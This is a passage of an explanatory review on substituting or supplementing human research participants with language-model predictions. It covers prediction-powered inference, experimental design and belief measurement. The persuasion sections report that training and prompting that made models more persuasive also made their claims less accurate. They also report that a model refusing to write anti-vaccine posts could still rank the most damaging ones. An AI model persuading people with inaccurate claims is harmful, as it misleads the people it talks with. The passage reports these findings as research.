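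The three models are small and old, and stronger ones may make smaller errors. But the check would be weak with any model, because accurate answers from untreated people cannot show how they would respond to the intervention.

### The leap from past studies to a new one

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine a common argument for replacing participants, known as validate-then-simulate:

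1. Give people and a model the same experimental materials.
2. Show that the model reproduces the human results.
3. Conclude that the model will also be right in a related setting, and use it there without people.

Researchers have used results from a few trust games to argue that models can be used to study human trust in general. Some would also use models to study small minorities, elites who rarely answer surveys, and people in the past. A model would save the most effort in these cases, but its predictions would also be the hardest to check, or impossible to check.

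Hullman and colleagues object to the third step because it assumes that the model's errors in the new setting will be like its errors in the old one, which the old data cannot show. Suppose a model has forecast 60 experiments without a serious mistake. If the next experiment were a random draw from the same pool, we could be 95% confident that the chance of a serious mistake was below about 5%. But researchers usually choose their next experiment because it differs from the earlier ones.

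Human experiments involve a similar extrapolation, since researchers often apply results from students to the general public. Both call for caution, but an experiment on a sample from the population of interest doesn't need the extra assumption that a model responds as those people do.

Hullman and colleagues still accept unadjusted forecasts for exploratory work, where the aim is to find promising hypotheses. For confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, they favour statistical methods that correct a model's answers with new human data.

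### What the Upworthy headline tests required

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, sets out the conditions for predicting an intervention's effect without participants. An A/B test randomly shows each user one of two versions of something and compares how the two groups respond. Spotify used the Upworthy Research Archive, which records how often readers clicked on different headlines for the same story in thousands of these tests. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate for a typical user.

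The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real treatment effect, whereas Hewitt and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found that predictions exaggerated effects. The studies differ in their models, prompts and outcomes, so the cause is unclear, but the contrast shows that no single correction works everywhere. Halving the raw predictions to allow for exaggeration would have left about 20% of the true effect.

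Spotify therefore used past tests to learn how predicted click rates corresponded to real ones. Applying that relationship to a new test without human data requires two assumptions.

The first is surrogacy, which means the model's prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects people's responses. Suppose a model predicts a 2% click rate for two headlines, but one attracts far more readers because it mentions an event that happened after the model was trained. The correction gives both headlines the same estimate because it uses only the model's prediction.

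The second is comparability, meaning that the relationship between predictions and human responses stays the same. If a predicted 2% corresponded to a real 1% in past headline tests but corresponds to 4% for a new video format, a correction learned from headlines will predict 1% when the real effect is 4%. More model predictions would not help in either case, because they would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

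The method of correction mattered as well. In held-out tests, a linear correction missed the human effect by 3.8 standard errors. The estimates from more flexible methods, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, did not differ significantly from the human effect, which is encouraging but does not prove that they are equal to it. Spotify also recommends averaging several model outputs for each headline, because random variation in single outputs biases the estimated effect towards zero.

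Headlines are close to an ideal case for this approach. The outcome is a click or no click, the treatments are short texts that differ only in wording, and there are thousands of earlier tests to learn from. Researchers can test both assumptions on past data, but not on a treatment nobody has tried. The assumptions become less plausible the more a new treatment differs from the old ones, so they are weakest for the interventions people know least about. A new argument for a familiar policy may be similar enough to earlier arguments for the assumptions to hold, but a month of conversations with a personalised chatbot is probably too different from one-page messages.

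The model can also change. A correction learned from one version may not work for the next, so a company would have to keep running some human tests even if its interventions stayed much the same.

### Memorised results

A model may forecast a published experiment correctly because its training data included the result. This is a serious concern for the study by Cui and colleagues, who took their experiments from leading journals of the previous decade.

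The evidence from Hewitt and colleagues is stronger because their archive included experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for those experiments, so recall of their results cannot explain it. GPT-4 may still have relied on similar published studies. Such studies are a legitimate basis for a forecast, as they are for a human expert, but they will help less when the intervention is unfamiliar.

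Memorisation can make a model look better on some famous experiments, but knowing a result does not guarantee that the model will reproduce it when it plays the participants one at a time. The studies that Liu and colleagues reconstructed include some of the most famous in psychology, such as Tversky and Kahneman's work on how the wording of a choice affects people's willingness to take risks, yet the models often failed to reach the human conclusions.

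One way to check whether a model is recalling a known item is to change a few words so that the item's meaning changes substantially. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that after such changes, models' answers diverged from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model specially trained on responses from psychology experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to new items. The models could have diverged from people because they recalled the familiar version or because they failed to understand the new one.

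The safest test set consists of experiments whose results became public only after the model's training cutoff. Researchers have to update it when they switch to a newer model, whose training data may include those results.

### Choosing what to test on people

Despite these objections, a forecast can be useful without replacing the experiment. In what Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate, the researcher uses a model to choose promising interventions and then tests them on people. Exaggerated forecasts do little harm here, because the researcher needs only a rough ranking to choose what to test.

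Suppose a researcher has many draft messages and keeps the quarter with the highest forecasts. If the effects and forecasts follow a normal distribution, then

*average true effect of the chosen messages ≈ average of all messages + 1.27 × correlation × standard deviation of the true effects.*

With the earlier correlation of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain is about 0.4 points. If the average message moves opinion by 2 points, the chosen messages will move it by about 2.4, which is a worthwhile improvement for very little money.

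The disadvantage of screening messages with a model is that the researcher never learns which rejected messages were good. Including a few randomly chosen rejected messages in the human test would show whether the model's ranking is useful for that kind of message. Asking people for forecasts also helps. As Bickley notes, the *Nature* study found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

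The ability to rank messages also has harmful uses. The same study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

Simulated participants can improve a study even when their answers are inaccurate. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find ambiguous questions. It has a language model answer a draft questionnaire as 50 personas and examines the reasoning the model produces before each answer. In one example, the question was how often people had encountered AI-generated content in the past month. Personas who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise it, while those who knew more answered "often". The question therefore measured both exposure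 to AI content and the ability to recognise it, and a researcher could fix it before recruiting anyone.

Twelve experienced researchers tried the system on their own studies and found it useful. It produced more criticisms that were new and high-quality than small human pilot studies, at a similar or lower cost. If two personas can reasonably interpret a question in different ways, the question needs rewriting, even if real people would have answered it differently from the personas.

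## Combining model ratings with a smaller human sample

A model's predictions can also contribute to the final estimate if researchers collect some human answers and use them to correct for the model's errors. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. It builds on an older idea from survey statistics, that inaccurate measurements of many cases can still be useful if researchers also measure a few of those cases accurately to estimate the size of the error.

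### Correcting a biased average

Suppose a researcher wants to know a population's average support for a new tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model predicts the answers of 10,000 people from their profiles, and its predictions average 62. The researcher then surveys 100 other people from the same population, called the calibration sample. The model predicts their answers too. Their real answers average 51 and the model's predictions for them average 60, so the model overestimates support by about 9 points. Subtracting 9 from 62 gives an estimate of 53.

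With *N* model ratings and *n* people in the calibration sample, the estimator is

*estimate = average of the N model ratings + average of (human answer − model rating) over the n people.*

A constant bias does not affect the result. If the model rated everyone 20 points higher, the first term would rise by 20 and the second would fall by 20.

We can also reach 53 by adding 2 to the human average of 51. The 2 is the difference between the model's average rating for the other 10,000 people (62) and for the 100 people in the sample (60). This difference suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few supporters of the tax.

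The uncertainty comes from both samples:

*variance = (variance of the model ratings ÷ N) + (variance of the human-minus-model errors ÷ n).*

With thousands of model ratings, the first term is close to zero. The second depends on how much the model's errors differ from person to person, so a model that rates everyone 9 points too high is more useful here than one that is right on average but 20 points too high or too low for each person.

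### Choosing how much weight to give the model

If the errors vary more than the human answers themselves, adding the model makes the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the model a weight, *λ*:

*estimate = human average + λ × (model average over the N cases − model average over the n people).*

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator. The weight with the smallest variance is

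*λ = covariance of human and model answers ÷ [(1 + n/N) × variance of the model ratings].*

Researchers estimate it from the calibration sample. In the tax example, suppose the human answers have a standard deviation of 20 and the model's have one of 15. The result depends on *r*, the correlation between human and model answers across individuals:

| Method | Estimate if r = 0.60 | Standard error | Estimate if r = 0.20 | Standard error |
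|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers alone | 51 | 2.00 | 51 | 2.00 |
| Model alone | 62 | 0.15 | 62 | 0.15 |
| Correction with a weight of 1 | 53 | 1.63 | 53 | 2.25 |
| Correction with the best weight | 52.6 | 1.60 | 51.5 | 1.96 |

The model alone has by far the smallest standard error, but standard errors don't measure bias. At a correlation of 0.20, the correction with a weight of 1 is less precise than the 100 human answers alone. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that when human and model answers vary equally, a weight of 1 improves precision only if the correlation is above 0.5. With the best weight, a poor model hardly reduces precision, because the weight falls towards zero.

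### How many people a model is worth

With unlimited model ratings, the variance of the weighted estimate is 1/*n* times

*variance of human answers − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of model ratings.*

The best weight is then the covariance divided by the variance of the model ratings. Substituting it leaves the variance of the human answers multiplied by (1 − *r*²). A survey without a model would need more people to achieve the same precision, and that number is the effective sample size:

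*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r²).*

| r | 100 people are worth | People saved for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 114 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.85 | 360 | 72% |

The digital twins in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.20, so using them would let a researcher recruit about four fewer people in every hundred.

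When the number of model ratings is limited, *r*² in the formula becomes *r*² × *N* ÷ (*N* + *n*). Ten model ratings per human answer give 91% of the possible reduction in variance, and twenty give 95%. In simulations from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the gains also levelled off at about 10 to 20 ratings per human answer. The extra ratings must cover new people or texts, because rating the same cases again can make each rating less noisy but doesn't increase *N*.

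### Which correlation belongs in the formula

This formula requires the correlation across individuals who answered the same question under the same conditions. The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported for GPT-4 can't be used here, because it compares average effects across studies.

A model could score perfectly on the first measure and fail completely on the second. This would happen if it gave everyone in the control group one answer and everyone in the treated group another, and the gap between the two always matched the measured effect. Its predicted effects would correlate perfectly with the measured ones across studies. But its answers would not vary within each group, so they would cancel out of the correction, and adding them to a sample of 100 people would make the estimate no more precise.

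In a study of belief updates, the relevant correlation is between the human and simulated *changes*. Chen, Guo and Li show this for any design that measures the same people twice. A model that always predicts no change therefore adds nothing to an estimate of the average change, even if it predicts final ratings well.

### Correcting a treatment effect

In an experiment, the researcher corrects each group's average separately, then subtracts the control average from the treated average. Suppose a model predicts that an argument for the tax raises average support from 62 to 72, an effect of 10 points. Compared with the human answers, the model's average is 9 points too high in the control group and 13 points too high in the treated group. With a weight of 1, the corrected averages are 53 and 59, so the estimated effect is 6 points.

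If *d* is the model's average over all the cases in a group minus its average over the people in that group who answered, the weighted version is

*effect = (treated human average + λ₁ × d₁) − (control human average + λ₀ × d₀).*

The variances of the two corrected averages add up. With unlimited model ratings and the best weights, the total is

*variance = [treated variance × (1 − r₁²) ÷ n₁] + [control variance × (1 − r₀²) ÷ n₀].*

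The groups have separate weights because a model may predict people's usual opinions better than their reactions to an argument. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes free software that can estimate both weights. The software can also use two predictions for each additional person, one with the intervention and one without. This often improves precision because a person with a high prediction in one condition usually has a high prediction in the other, so subtracting one prediction from the other removes much of the variation they share.

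Arbour and colleagues argue that experimenters need no new method because they can add the model's prediction to an ordinary regression that compares the two groups, as they might add age or education. The regression estimates how much weight to give the prediction. Adding the prediction can improve precision even when the model rates only the actual participants, because random assignment leaves small chance differences between the groups, and the predictions help to remove them.

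The test used two experiments from the Twin-2K-500 project, with about 600 people in each. One experiment compared an opt-in choice with an opt-out choice for organ donation, and the other made the same comparison for green energy. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from their earlier survey answers.

| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect from human answers alone | +4.4 points | +24.7 points |
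| Effect when twins supply each person's missing answer, uncorrected | −27.8 points | −19.6 points |
| Correlation between people and twins (r) | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Change in variance, correction with a weight of 1 | +36% | +8% |
| Change in variance, regression | −2% | −14% |

The uncorrected method compares each person's real answer with the twin's prediction for the other condition. For green energy, it turned a large positive effect into a large negative one. For organ donation, the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Regression left both human estimates unchanged and made them slightly more precise, as if the sample of 600 had been about 695 people for green energy and about 613 for organ donation.

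Ordinary data often did as well as LLM predictions, or better. Predictions from a simple regression on ten measures from people's earlier survey answers had correlations of 0.20 and 0.38. In a separate experiment with 5,000 users of an online platform, an LLM's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%. Each user's own past behaviour reduced it by 15.5%, and using both reduced it by 16.4%. A persuasion researcher who can ask people for their prior beliefs should therefore do that before paying for LLM predictions.

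### The mixed-subjects design

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses PPI to plan experiments. It treats human participants' answers as the reference and the model's predictions as potentially informative observations. Researchers first estimate the correlation between the two in a pilot study. They then use the effective sample size and the price of each kind of answer to choose the cheapest combination that can detect the expected effect.

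The savings were modest in their own application. Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, report that adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.35.

Better predictions would considerably change what a budget can buy. In an example by van Loon and Kanopka, a person costs $5, a prediction costs one cent and the budget is $5,000. Spending everything on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060. The software instead recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 additional cases, which lowers it to 0.043. But the example uses artificial data in which the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.64 and 0.77. If the correlation were 0.20, the 970 people and the predictions would be as informative as at most about 1,010 people alone, barely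 more than the 1,000 the budget would cover without the model.

Arbour and colleagues object that treating predictions as additional subjects changes the question, because the result then describes a mixture of people and simulations. That would be true if a researcher pooled all the answers, but it doesn't seem to apply to the PPI estimator, which uses the predictions only in a difference between two model averages whose expected value is zero.

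### Savings in surveys

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four methods to simulate answers to a US dietary survey and two Pew opinion questions. Without correction, each method's average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value. Correcting the estimates with 100 human answers, and giving the simulated answers the best weight, reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. The effective sample size rose by between 1% and 14%, depending on the survey and the method. When the simulated answers had a weight of 1, the effective sample size fell by about a third or more on average.

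Most of the drop in error was due to the 100 people's ratings. The best weights on the model ratings averaged only 0.05 to 0.30, so the corrected estimates were close to the human averages. The gain in effective sample size is a better measure of the model's contribution than the drop in error.

Researchers may save more by changing which questions they ask people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied 68 questions from Twin-2K-500 and 133 from a large US election survey. PPI++ alone reduced the average squared error by 3.6% on the first set and 1.5% on the second. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, so the model did not help with those questions.

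They then varied the number of people who answered each question. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the best number for each is proportional to

*√[variance of human answers × (1 − r²)].*

For example, if two questions have equally varied answers but the model's correlation is 0.8 on the first and zero on the second, the first needs 60 people for every 100 who answer the second. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimated these quantities for new questions from similar questions in past surveys. This raised the total reduction in squared error to 11.4% and 10.5%, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer human answers. Since PPI++ reduced error so little by itself, much of the additional gain probably came from asking more people the questions whose answers vary most. A researcher with good records of past surveys could choose how many people to ask each question in this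 way without a model.

Results for preferences between texts are similar. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ on 5,360 human preference comparisons and found that it helped only marginally because the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. A version that first learned which comparisons the model was likely to get right did significantly better.

The weak predictions are the main problem, since the same method needs far less human labeling when predictions are accurate. In a biological example by Chen, Guo and Li, a model identified cell types almost perfectly, and the number of cells that experts had to label fell from 785 to 306.

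Hullman and colleagues point out that human answers may never be that predictable, because people answer the same question differently at different times. If two sets of answers from the same people correlate at 0.6, and the fluctuations are random, even a perfect prediction of everyone's stable opinion would have an *r*² of only 0.6. With that prediction, 100 people would give as precise an estimate as 250 people without it. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to estimate the correction reliably still needs the model. A small study often won't need it, but a saving of 10% could matter in a large health trial.

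### Assumptions behind the correction

PPI makes assumptions about the human sample, although it does not assume that the model is accurate. First, the calibration sample must come from the target population. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction removes bias because the model's average over the calibration sample and its average over the larger sample estimate the same population average. If the model is 9 points too high for students and 2 points too high for everyone else, calibrating only on students will make the estimate for the general public up to 7 points too low. Researchers can avoid this by sampling at random from the target population, or by sampling with known probabilities and weighting the answers accordingly.

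Most versions of PPI assume that researchers choose cases for human rating without using earlier human answers, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Researchers who keep requesting votes on whichever two chatbots look closest in the votes so far need a version that allows this kind of selection.

Second, the human answers must cover the same intervention, question and model set-up. In the tax experiment, the model's average was 9 points too high without the argument and 13 points too high with it. A researcher with human answers only from the control group would subtract 9 from both averages and report an effect of 10 points instead of 6. A new argument, a reworded question or an updated model also requires new human answers.

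Third, the researcher must not have used the calibration answers to tune the model. A model usually fits the answers it was trained on better than new ones, so its errors on those answers will understate its errors on new ones. The same problem arises if the researcher tries 50 prompts and keeps the one that best fits the calibration sample. One solution is to use some of the human answers for tuning and the rest for correction. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction. Another solution is cross-fitting, in which the researcher splits the sample into parts and measures the errors on each part with a model tuned on the others.

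This requirement allows the model to have read about similar experiments, or even this one, as long as it has not learned from these participants' answers. The new human answers will still reveal its errors. But the predictions must not use a participant's actual outcome, so the prompt cannot include, for example, someone's explanation of their final answer.

The sample also has to be large enough for the standard formulas to work. Chen, Guo and Li found that their formulas were least accurate with fewer than about 25 human answers, and that very skewed answers made the problem worse.

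### Accurate overall but wrong for a subgroup

A correction can remove the error in a population's average while increasing the error for some of its members. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B. The model is 10 points too high for group A and 10 points too low for group B, so its average error is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. Subtracting 8 from every rating gives:

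| | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (90%) | +10 | +2 |
| Group B (10%) | −10 | −18 |
| Everyone | +8 | 0 |

The overall estimate is now exactly right, but the error for group B has nearly doubled.

When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction in the dietary survey, the error in estimated calorie intake fell for six of the seven groups they examined. It fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

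One remedy is to correct each group with its own human answers, but a random sample of 100 people would include only about ten from group B. If the model's errors within that group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correction has a standard error of 6.3 points, and more model ratings cannot reduce it. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, identify this as the main limitation when human answers are scarce.

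Using a correction estimated from other groups brings back the bias. Emmenegger and colleagues instead use the other groups to learn how model ratings translate into human answers, then correct the translated ratings with the target group's own answers. They prove that, in large samples, this improves on PPI++ only if the relationship between model ratings and human answers is curved, for example if model ratings of 60 and 90 both correspond to human answers of about 55. If the relationship is a straight line, the weight in PPI++ already makes the adjustment.

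A researcher who needs a reliable estimate for group B should therefore recruit more people from it. With 100 members of the group, the standard error of the correction falls to 2 points. The researcher can then give the group's answers less weight in the overall average, so that they count for 10% of it, matching group B's share of the population.

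## What to measure in people before and after the intervention

Every correction of this kind treats the human answers as the truth, so the result is only as good as the questions people answered. Economists have studied how to write such questions for information experiments, which give some people a fact and measure how their beliefs and decisions change. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews this work, and most of its advice also applies to studies of arguments or conversations with an AI.

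Suppose a city charged drivers to enter its centre during a one-year trial. A researcher wants to know how people's beliefs about the charge change when they discuss it with an AI for ten minutes.

### Before the conversation

The first question should ask for the probability of one specific claim: "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the charge cut traffic by at least 10%?" A verbal scale is easier to answer but harder to interpret. As Haaland and colleagues point out, people disagree about what share of immigrants in a population counts as "very low", so two people with the same belief may choose different words. Vague answers can also make it unclear whether the evidence should raise or lower someone's estimate. A person who says the charge had a "small" effect might mean 3% or 15%, and learning that the true figure was 10% should raise the first estimate and lower the second.

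Unless researchers measure beliefs before the intervention, opposite changes can cancel out unnoticed, as Claude's would have in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment that told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had overestimated their position and others had underestimated it, so the same accurate information moved their beliefs in opposite directions.

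Many people find probabilities difficult, and some answer 50% when they mean "I have no idea". Visual aids, such as a labeled slider, reduce the problem. Researchers can also ask about the same belief in a second way, which helps them estimate measurement error but makes the survey longer.

The next thing to measure is how sure people are of their answer. Two people might both say that traffic fell by 2%, one after reading the city's report and the other as a guess. Haaland and colleagues recommend a confidence question because it distinguishes people who firmly hold a false belief from people who don't know. A researcher who leaves it out may report that the AI overturned a firm belief when it only replaced a guess.

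Participants should then say how much they had heard about the charge and answer a few factual questions about it. Familiarity was one of the few characteristics that predicted belief updates in Pohl and colleagues' study. If the conversation changes nobody's mind, these answers help show whether the argument was weak or people already knew it. Asking the factual questions again after the conversation separates people who learned the facts but kept their opinion from people who did not learn them.

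Measuring prior beliefs may bias the answers people give after the intervention. They may repeat their first answer to appear consistent, or work out what the researcher hopes to find. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies that looked for such effects, one on the economy and one on political attitudes, and neither found much. The information gained is usually worth this small risk.

### Paying for honest answers

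People sometimes give the answer that suits their political side instead of the one they believe. In some experiments, paying people for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, such as the unemployment rate. Payment seems to make little difference on questions outside politics. If the answer is online, payment may just encourage people to look it up.

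A badly designed payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a participant receives $10 times the probability they gave to the correct answer. Someone who believes the traffic claim is 70% likely can expect to earn $5.80 by answering honestly (0.7 × $7 + 0.3 × $3), but $7.00 by answering 100%.

The quadratic scoring rule removes this incentive:

*payment = $10 × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²],*

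where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For the same person:

| Stated probability | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| 70% (honest) | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.80 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

An honest answer gives the highest expected payment, but a slightly dishonest one pays almost as much. The expected loss is $10 × (stated probability − real belief)², so misstating a belief by 10 percentage points costs an average of ten cents.

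The rule also assumes that people care only about the expected payment. Someone who dislikes risk might answer 50% because that guarantees $7.50. The binarized scoring rule avoids this problem by paying a fixed prize and using the score as the chance of winning it. An answer of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the claim is true and a 51% chance if it is false. In theory, anyone who wants the prize should then answer honestly, whatever they think of risk.

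In practice, participants often do not report their beliefs truthfully under the binarized scoring rule. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that information about the rule's incentives made people report less truthfully. When participants simply chose among the available payment schemes, most did not pick the one that was best in theory. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

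The false answers leaned towards the middle of the scale, which would make a persuasion study underestimate belief updates. If someone's belief moves from 20% to 80%, but the answers they give are both shifted a third of the way towards 50%, the researcher records a change from 30% to 70%, which is 40 points instead of 60.

Haaland and colleagues advise telling participants only that honest answers are in their interest, and giving the scoring formula to anyone who asks. The researcher should also delay payment until after the last measurement, because the amount can reveal the correct answer. Scoring rules work only for claims that researchers can check, so they cannot be used for a question such as whether the city *should* keep the charge.

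### After the conversation

Participants should answer belief questions with the same wording and scale before and after the intervention. Otherwise the researcher can't tell a change of belief from a reaction to the new wording or scale.

If the AI gives people a number, researchers can also calculate how far each person moved towards it, known as the learning rate:

*learning rate = (later estimate − earlier estimate) ÷ (number given − earlier estimate).*

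Suppose the AI says that traffic fell by 14%. Someone whose estimate moves from 4% to 9% has a learning rate of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the AI's figure. Someone who moves from 12% to 14% has a learning rate of 1, because they accepted the AI's figure completely, even though their estimate changed less.

A person may also type a number close to 14 just because they recently saw it. To detect this, Haaland and colleagues suggest adding a question with a different scale or with verbal answers. They also recommend asking at the end how credible people found the information, because someone may understand a message and still distrust its source.

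Some questions should cover claims that the conversation did not. These show whether people learned something general or only what to say about one claim, as the related questions did in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that a meta-analysis of attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs found larger effects when the questionnaire covered the same beliefs as the arguments. A study that asks only about the claim discussed may therefore exaggerate how widely people's views changed.

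It is also useful to measure beliefs that the intervention was not meant to change. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. If those people then spent less, the researcher could not assume that their beliefs about inflation were the reason. The extra questions can also cover attitudes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues measured how favourably people viewed Jews as well as whether they believed the theory under discussion.

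The related claims should include true ones. An AI that made people doubt everything would look successful in a study that measured only belief in false claims.

The last measurement comes after a delay, usually one to eight weeks in information experiments. Without this follow-up, a researcher may mistake a brief reaction for a lasting change. The delay also reduces the influence of numbers people have just seen and of their wish to appear consistent. Some economists present the follow-up as a separate study, with its own invitation and consent form and unrelated questions first, to reduce people's wish to please the researcher. A longer delay provides a stronger test of whether the change lasts, but more people drop out.

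### Conspiracy beliefs over two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used most of these measures. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known false conspiracy theories and three true ones from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They then described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated that sentence on the same scale.

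This procedure let people state what they actually believed but relied on the model to summarise their beliefs correctly, so the researchers excluded anyone whose theory it had summarised inaccurately. They also excluded people who did not describe a genuine conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.

The remaining participants had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which took 8.4 minutes on average. For 60% of them, the model argued against their theory. The others discussed a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone rated their own theory and the other theories again straight afterwards, and the researchers invited them back after ten days and after two months.

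Belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the comparison group. After the conversation, 27% of treated participants rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The effect did not shrink significantly at either follow-up. About a third of each group had dropped out by two months, which could exaggerate the lasting effect if people whose belief had returned were less likely to take part. When the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, they still found an effect of 12.7 points.

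Belief in the related claims changed much less. Average belief in the other theories fell by about 3 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the comparison group. For theories that participants had originally rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 points in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the AI would have appeared to cause the full 9.4-point drop.

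Only 1.2% of participants had named a true theory, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the effect on them differed from the effect on everyone else. This is encouraging, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few of them.

In the second experiment, participants no longer rated the 15 theories first, because doing so might have reminded them of theories they would not otherwise have mentioned. The researchers also reworded the question about which theory people found convincing. In this experiment, 65% of participants reported believing a conspiracy theory, compared with 72% in the first. Either change could explain the difference.

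The researchers also asked each person how important the theory was to their view of the world. The AI was less effective when the theory mattered more to the person, but it still lowered belief by about 6 points among people who gave the highest rating. Without that question, a reader could suspect that the AI had changed only beliefs that people hardly cared about.

The attempts to measure behaviour went less well. Treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, but their willingness to join a protest in support of it did not fall significantly. An earlier version of the protest question did not specify whether the protest supported or opposed the theory. The researchers also asked people to sign a petition that GPT-4 Turbo had written against their theory. Crowd workers later checked 404 of these petitions and judged that only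 49% opposed the participant's theory. A petition for a believer in hidden aliens, for example, might call for greater openness about aliens. The researchers could not use the result, and a small pilot would probably have revealed the problem.

In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that their public dataset contained extra rows. That September, they released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The corrected summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, but the more detailed figures above come from the original article. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found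 AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Political opinions and the accuracy of arguments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) measured persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. With so many issues, the results are unlikely to depend on a few unusual topics.

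The researchers wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and different prompts by up to 27%, while personalising the arguments and using larger models mattered less. These increases are relative, so if a conversation normally moves opinion by 10 points, a 51% increase would make that about 15.

They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A study that only compared ratings before and after the conversations would have missed this and might have recommended the most misleading methods. Costello and colleagues did a similar but smaller check, in which a professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims from their conversations true and one misleading.

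A study of a political position should also ask participants about some of the model's factual claims, because checking whether those claims are true does not show whether people believed them. Someone may come to support a congestion charge because of a false claim about traffic, or may reject the claim and be persuaded by something else.

### Measuring preferences

Preference studies usually show people two options and ask them to choose. Each option should come first for half the participants. If 60% choose option A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its average support is 55%. Always showing A first would give 60%.

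People should be able to say that they have no preference. Suppose 30% of people prefer A, 10% prefer B and 60% don't mind. If they all have to choose, and those who don't mind split evenly, A gets 60% of the choices. A would also get 60% if 60% of people preferred A and 40% preferred B, so a forced choice can't show whether most people would be content with either option.

Some people will choose "no preference" to finish quickly, though. One check is to attach a small bonus to one option. A person who really doesn't mind should take that option.

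Repeating some choices later, in the opposite order and with other questions in between, shows how stable preferences are. Suppose each person has a settled preference and gives the answer that matches it with probability *q*. If the two answers vary independently,

*share who repeat their choice = q² + (1 − q)².*

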